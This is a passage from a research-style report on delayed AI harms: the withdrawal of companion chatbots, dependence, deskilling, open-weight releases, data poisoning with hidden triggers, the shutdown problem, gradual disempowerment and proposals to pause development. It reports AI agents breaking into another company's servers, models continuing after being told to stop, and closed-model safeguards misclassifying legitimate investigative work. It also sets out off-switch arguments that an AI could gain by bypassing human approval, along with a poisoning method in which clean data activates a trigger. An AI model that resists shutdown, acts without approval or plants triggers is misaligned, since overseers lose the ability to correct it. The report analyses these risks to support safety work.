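*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this kind of hurt. It lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or shut down an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, the study used software to detect expressions of distress in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11%, although the last estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The increase in stress faded at a rate that would eliminate it in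 about two weeks.

Reactions were worse when the change removed something the relationship depended on, even if the service kept running. They were also worse when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or continued access to the old model. These results are limited because the software classified posts and did not diagnose anyone. For most kinds of change, the researchers also included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the sample favours upsetting ones.

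Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or regulatory reasons. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide led to legal and regulatory pressure. Later research found that losing access was very distressing for some of these users. A company therefore has to weigh the harm of continuing against the harm of stopping, as doctors do with a patient who depends on a brain stimulator. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before the end of an immersive AI conversation reduced their sense of loss. This makes advance notice worth giving, but a company that has just discovered an urgent danger may not have time for it.

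Users' attachment to a model also makes a company less likely to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers attachment a safety problem in its own right, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The case of GPT-4o partly supports this view. Protests kept the model available for another six months, but OpenAI still withdrew it, so this was at most a mild case of lock-in.

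### Dependence and loneliness

People can spot flattery in one conversation, but emotional dependence takes longer to develop. Most trials that have looked for it lasted about a month.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who spent more time on it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialising less with other people, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so unhappiness may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better or worse off not using one.

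Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to isolating the cause. They altered a model internally to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

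In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People grew sadder about conversations ending, particularly with the relationship-seeking versions, though much of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A month with a warmer model made no discernible difference to participants' emotional or social health. A single conversation did not affect how much people wanted AI companionship a month later, so a one-conversation test would have missed the effect.

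The evidence is weaker for longer periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spent less time with other people in person. This path accounted for a difference of only about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being for each standard deviation of difference in intensity. The researchers measured later use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first, and almost two thirds of the original participants did not complete the later survey.

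### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI for a task may become worse at doing it alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked on 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant and then did three more unaided. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. In the first experiment the gap was 17 percentage points, but the researchers had screened out weak participants in a way that may have exaggerated it. People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but in the second the difference could have been due to chance.

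The sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. The results show that help can displace practice, but not that anyone permanently lost a skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop could reflect a loss of skill, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to that interpretation. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

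A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. However, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, and the AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. Loss of skill remains a plausible risk, but nobody has yet demonstrated it convincingly in experienced doctors.

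### How long a staged release would have to last

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few people first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. For the April update, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, then released it to everyone over two days and monitored it for two more. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first. These steps might well have caught the April fault, because it was visible from the start.

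Staged releases are less suited to detecting slow effects. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models had their greatest advantage in the first session, so a short trial would have favoured the trait that later produced attachment without any benefit to health. A randomised stage lasting a month could have revealed this. An effect that takes a year to appear would need a much longer stage, but GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for only 451 days, by Wu's count, so a year-long first stage would have taken up most of that time. OpenAI also made five major updates to the model in less than a year, so researchers who followed the same users for twelve months would have been studying several different versions.

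A company is therefore unlikely to stage the release of a single version for long enough to find such effects. It could instead study a trait that many versions share. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing, and that a typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A company could randomly assign some willing users to a less warm version of whichever model was current, for a year or more, and compare them with everyone else. Most people would still be exposed while the study ran, but the company would recognise a slow harm sooner.

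### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because people used it through OpenAI's computers. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable equipment can then download this "open-weight" model, run it privately, change it and pass it on.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight release as irreversible, because nobody can roll back all the copies. The developer can take down the official download and publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it, and existing copies don't decay over time the way CFCs in the atmosphere do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which was being downloaded more than 3 million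 times a month. If someone discovered a dangerous ability after six months at that rate, people would already have downloaded the model about 18 million times, though one user can account for many downloads.

People who wanted the dangerous ability would have the strongest reason to keep the old version. They could also remove its safeguards, as people have already done with thousands of open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one person's harmful modification can spread to others, and that the developer can't see how anyone is using the model. Running and modifying the largest models still takes expertise and a lot of computing power, which for now limits this danger mainly to well-funded groups. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still use export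 controls after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

Most of the protection therefore has to come before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's practical knowledge of dangerous biology in advance and found it only 1.2 percentage points behind one of the company's best closed models. Such a test covers only the dangers that the testers think of, and the April update shows how easily they can overlook one. If they do, the developer cannot roll back a model whose weights are already public.

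Defenders of open release argue that it also makes people safer. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a letter not to prohibit it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies acknowledged real risks but said that open models make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and let outsiders find and fix flaws. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models misclassified their work as an attack.

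The claim about transparency is well founded, because Kirk and colleagues could not have altered their model internally without access to its weights. Open weights also protect users from the loss that GPT-4o's users suffered, since no company can take a downloaded model away. The claim about fixing flaws is weaker. Outsiders may find a flaw sooner, but the correction reaches only people who install it.

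Some of the benefits of open release don't require publishing everything at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its use. For instance, a developer could offer a model through its own computers for a year before publishing the weights. That would give slow or hidden faults time to appear while the developer could still withdraw the model, though users who wanted the weights would have to wait.

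### Harmless data that create a hidden fault

A fault can also stay hidden inside the model. Poisoned data are training examples that someone has tampered with to give a model an unwanted behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing in clean examples can make the poisoned ones take effect, though people usually expect clean examples to dilute the poison or at least not strengthen it.

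In a harmless demonstration, researchers gave a small language model extra training on lists of numbers written by another model told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added many ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a message contained a particular name, and never otherwise. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from about 7% to 16% under one kind of instruction, but not under ordinary instructions.

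The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the name, so the model can associate the odd behaviour with the task, which doesn't come up in normal conversation. Clean examples of the same task prevent this by leaving the name as the only clue.

A company could therefore test a batch of data on its own, find it harmless and add it to a larger collection in which it becomes harmful. Tests of the finished model would also look normal unless they happened to include the trigger, so the fault might not appear until long after release.

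The experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, with data that the researchers designed. Nobody has shown the effect in the initial training of a large model. The researchers also mixed the two kinds of data in one round of training, so they did not show that a fault can lie dormant in a finished model until someone trains it further.

If such faults do occur in large models, rolling back will help only if the company returns to a version it trained before the bad data was added. It would have to keep old versions, and a record of the data used to train each one, for longer than a fault might take to appear.

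## Switching off advanced AI and pausing its development

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model did nothing to prevent it. Some researchers worry that a more capable AI system might resist being shut down, for instance by copying itself to other computers or blocking people's access to its power supply. Even if a system stopped at once, its work would stay in use, and some of it might have gone into building the system's successors.

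### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard. A machine that never does anything will leave its button alone, but an agent that is good at pursuing a goal will usually achieve more by staying on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This doesn't require a survival instinct, and saying that a machine prefers something means only that it reliably chooses it.

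Thornley proves three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions, such as ranking two prospects the same way whatever other options are available. The first is that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The second is that agents that distinguish finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. Patience is useful in any long project, but it can also make an agent hard to shut down.

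### The off-switch game

One proposed solution is to build a machine that isn't sure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much the human would value an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

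Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judged correctly would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision would be worth 6 on average. The robot gains by not disabling the switch, because the human uses it only when the action would do harm.

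If the human judges correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth

0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4

| Chance that the human judges correctly | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

Waiting is at least as good as acting only if *q* is at least 0.6, the same as the robot's confidence that the action is good. This threshold equals the robot's confidence whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, so if the robot is 90% sure, waiting is at least as good only if the human is right at least 90% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

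They also derive a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to wait = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *μ* is the value the robot expects and *σ*² is the variance of its beliefs. The term *r* measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is less certain has more reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the human sometimes errs, a robot keeps its switch only if it is uncertain. But making a robot as unsure as possible would make it bad at choosing what to propose.

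### When the harm is still out of sight

Delayed effects lower *q*, because a person can judge what an action does this week much better than what it will do in ten years. Suppose that every bad action in the example looks fine at first, so the human approves everything. The human is then right 60% of the time, and waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. The robot gains nothing by waiting or by resisting, and the human's veto prevents none of the bad actions. If the human suspects hidden harm and blocks one in six of the good actions, while still approving all the bad ones, *q* falls to 0.5 and the robot does better by acting without approval.

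When an AI is confident that an action is good, even a small rate of human error can remove its reason to ask first. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an AI assistant that thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user's answer is always reliable. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is worth more on average. Users may mislead the assistant because they are lying, deceiving themselves or speaking over a bad line. Neth adds that the same reasoning applies to permanent changes, such as a plan to stop global warming that turns the sky orange forever.

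The machine may also have information that people don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe someone who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant can tell which of the two the deletion program works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

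| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Computer runs the new system | −1, because nothing happens | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though both want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly. A machine that could foresee delayed effects better than people would have a similar advantage. Informing people better may not help, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which the machine should ask less often when the human is better informed.

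### Does any of this make a catastrophe likely?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these arguments support fears of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Those fears depend on the stronger claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when it is about to cause such a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that each of the usual arguments for this claim needs substantial further assumptions.

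The argument that staying on helps with almost any goal does not account for agents that have many goals, including respect for people's wishes. A catastrophe would also defeat many of those goals. A machine built to run a profitable hotel, for example, could not do so in a world without guests. Several groups, including Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) in *ShutdownMod*, have found that current models sometimes carry on when told to stop. Thorstad accepts such findings but replies that we can infer little from the existing evidence about what a model would do if carrying on meant catastrophe.

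Thornley's first theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, a machine asked to shut down learns that people expect harm, and if it cares about their wishes, it would not be indifferent to defying them.

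Another theorem, from Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), concerns situations that an agent never met in training. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. If shutting down is best under one of these sets, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces another set, under which staying on is best if the agent is patient enough. Nine such states allow nine swaps, so at most about one set in ten favours shutdown.

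Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one, and current models also apply general lessons to new cases. An agent that had learned to stop when asked would probably also honour an unfamiliar request to stop.

The best reply to Thorstad starts with the kind of machine Thorstad finds reassuring, one that cares what people want and learns from what they tell it. Neth's hotel assistant is such a machine, and it may still do better by not asking people what they want. It can care about their welfare and still ignore them if it trusts its own plan more than their judgement. When harm is delayed, people would have to ask it to stop before they had much evidence to show it. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't prove a catastrophe is likely, and this argument doesn't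 either. But concern for human wishes isn't enough to guarantee a shutdown, and the value of keeping options open gives people a reason to work on the problem before they know how serious it is.

### What shutdownable agents would cost

Thorstad also argues that the proposed solutions make agents less useful. Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long (*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, 2025). Such an agent would try to do well however long it ran, but would have no preference about how long that was.

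*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) includes a training question in which a model can shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis that scores 5 out of 10, or shut down after 100,000 steps and deliver one that scores 9. An ordinary agent would choose the 9. The proposed agent chooses at random, and if it picks each option half the time, it averages 7, two points less than the ordinary agent. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit, since the agent would choose in the same way however much the extra time was worth.

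Cullen and colleagues trained four language models in this way and scored their usefulness at 0.990 to 0.998 out of 1. However, their measure compares each answer with the best one possible in the time the model chose, so it counts the 5 and the 9 as equally perfect. They acknowledge that the average task score would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. The training did lower the share of answers in which the models paid to change when they would be shut down, by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with training on an ordinary reward.

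If an agent's owners decide how long it runs, its indifference to time loses them little. They lose more when the agent would have to secure the time itself. In one of the test questions, putting some effort into this would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but the ideal agent refuses. That loss seems modest, though Thorstad's examples show that it could be much larger in other tasks.

### What a successful shutdown leaves behind

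Even if an AI system stops as soon as someone asks, its work remains, and at AI companies that work now includes much of what goes into the next model. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

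Flaws in an AI model's work could remain after the model is shut down. Suppose a model makes 100,000 changes to a company's code each month, and one in 10,000 contains a flaw that matters only in rare conditions. After six months, there are 60 flaws among 600,000 changes. Shutting the model down prevents new flaws, but somebody still has to find and remove the old ones.

Companies also train models on text that earlier models wrote, and Clarke and colleagues' experiment suggests that reading such text may not reveal what a model will learn from it. If a company built a new model every three months and took a year to discover a fault, four later models might have inherited it, and a full rollback would mean giving up all four. The fault may not carry over, since people test each new model and a better model may find its predecessor's mistakes. Even so, whoever withdraws a model also has to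 check anything it helped to build.

Decisions that people have already acted on are harder to revisit. A bank that stops using a faulty model to assess loans can reopen an old application, but the house the applicant wanted may have been sold years ago.

Shutting down a model that institutions rely on can also cause harm. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. If hospitals and tax offices had spent five years reorganising their work around a model, removing it would be more like the termination shock that could follow a sudden end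 to artificial cooling.

### Losing control gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no machine resists shutdown. Economies and governments have served people's interests reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over these roles, companies and states will have less reason to keep people content, and strikes, boycotts and votes may have less influence. The changes could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that profit from automation spend the money lobbying for laws that favour it.

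An off switch does little to prevent delayed harm because each step toward dependence on AI looks reversible. A ministry that replaces its analysts with AI can rehire them next year. Twenty years later, the analysts have retired, nobody has trained new ones, and the officials who could reverse the decision rely on AI to advise them on whether to do so. By the time the harm from this lock-in is obvious, people may have lost the power to do anything about it.

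Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that this is implausible if companies learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them of the danger and help them prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company might understand the danger and still automate, because it would otherwise lose business to rivals.

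The historical evidence is mixed. Some governments funded by oil revenue need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway remained democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests that the outcome depends on what people protect in advance. The argument is also hard to test because nobody can say when the harm should appear.

### Duties to stop and duties to repair

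Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and passengers went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. An escalator's danger is visible and anyone may press the button, whereas with AI, people may disagree about whether there is a danger, and it is often unclear who has the authority to act.

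Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI did harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. A system that someone stops early enough may never cause an incident, so this figure doesn't show how often people fail to stop dangerous AI. Where a stop was possible, the main reason it didn't happen was a lack of legal or institutional measures for informational, economic and societal harms, and a lack of technical measures for physical harms and AI agents.

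The law does little to fill these gaps. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping AI systems. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. Congress has passed no law for stopping AI systems, and the June order to Anthropic was an export-control directive.

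The European Union's AI Act is more specific. People overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. The requirement was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027. The Act does not define a safe state or, as Perez notes, specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

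A duty to repair would cover the harm that stopping an AI system can't undo. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, come close to such a duty. They let people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, and they allow up to 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to appear. That limit is unusually generous, though some of the illnesses that DES caused took longer to appear. Money is the weakest substitute in Bergen's ranking, and nobody can easily sue over a general loss of skill or influence.

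Repairing damage also requires knowing which system caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Experts are beginning to give recovery more attention. In 2026 an international group that sets priorities for AI safety research listed society's ability to withstand and recover from failures as a separate priority, because prevention alone had proved insufficient. It also included the ability to interrupt AI agents among its principles for managing them. Perez proposes legal duties covering both interruption and recovery. Companies would have to maintain a way to stop an AI agent at every point where stopping it is possible. They would also need safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that don't use AI. Fallbacks would also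 make stopping less harmful, since a hospital can switch off a model with less disruption if its staff can work without it.

### Which harms would show in 90 days?

Some people want to slow the process by which each AI model helps build the next. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September, as Perez reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

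Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The wait comes at the right point, because it gives people time to find a fault before later models can inherit it. The number of faults it would catch depends on how soon they appear, and the cases in earlier sections give some idea of that timing.

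| Harm | When people noticed or measured it | Would a wait of 60 to 90 days catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Within three days | Yes |
| Attachment to a relationship-seeking chatbot | After four weeks of regular use | Yes, if someone runs a trial |
| The false tip to the Philadelphia police | After about ten weeks | At 90 days, but not at 60 |
| Doctors' possible loss of skill | After about three months, and still disputed | Probably not |
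| Lower well-being among heavy chatbot users | After about a year | No |
| A hidden fault with a rare trigger | When someone happens to use the trigger | Only by luck |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps after decades | No |

The wait would mostly reveal faults in the model's own behaviour, and only if somebody was using the model in realistic conditions. It would mostly miss slow changes in people and institutions.

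Waiting without seeing any harm could also create false confidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a harm is already on its way. By Liski and Salanié's formula, 90 days without any sign of it reduce that chance to about 1% if such harms take a month to appear on average. The chance falls only to 16% if they take a year on average, and to 19% if they take five years.

Researchers could use the wait to look for early signs of delayed harm, for example by examining the model's internal workings, searching for hidden triggers and comparing the code it writes with code from older models. Companies could also keep monitoring after the wait ended, and record which later models each model had helped to build. They could then at least trace a fault that appeared in the second year.

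### Objections to pausing

The most common objection is that delay leads to more deaths, since stronger AI may speed up medical research. This is a strong objection to a long general pause, which Amodei also opposes, but a weaker one to the 90-day wait, because people could use the new model in the meantime and only its successor would be delayed. If a company would otherwise build a much stronger model every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most half, and probably less, since staff and older models could keep working.

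If only the most careful companies pause development, less careful ones could take the lead, which is a good reason to prefer a law to a voluntary promise. But one country's law doesn't bind companies elsewhere, and people would keep modifying open-weight models despite it. An international agreement would need a way to check what happens inside companies, and a model helping with research is much harder to detect from outside than CFC-11 in the air.

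Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The wait would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The accusation is more plausible for the rest of the plan, which includes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, because large companies can absorb those costs more easily than small ones. Exempting smaller developers from these requirements until their models reached a set level of capability would partly address the accusation.

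A longer pause might also lead to a bigger jump in capability than any before it, because companies could keep buying chips during the pause and use them to train the first model afterwards. People would then have less experience with models nearly as strong as the new one, and less chance of finding a fault while it was still small. A pause that also limited the growth in computing power would reduce this risk, but it would be harder to agree on and more expensive to maintain.
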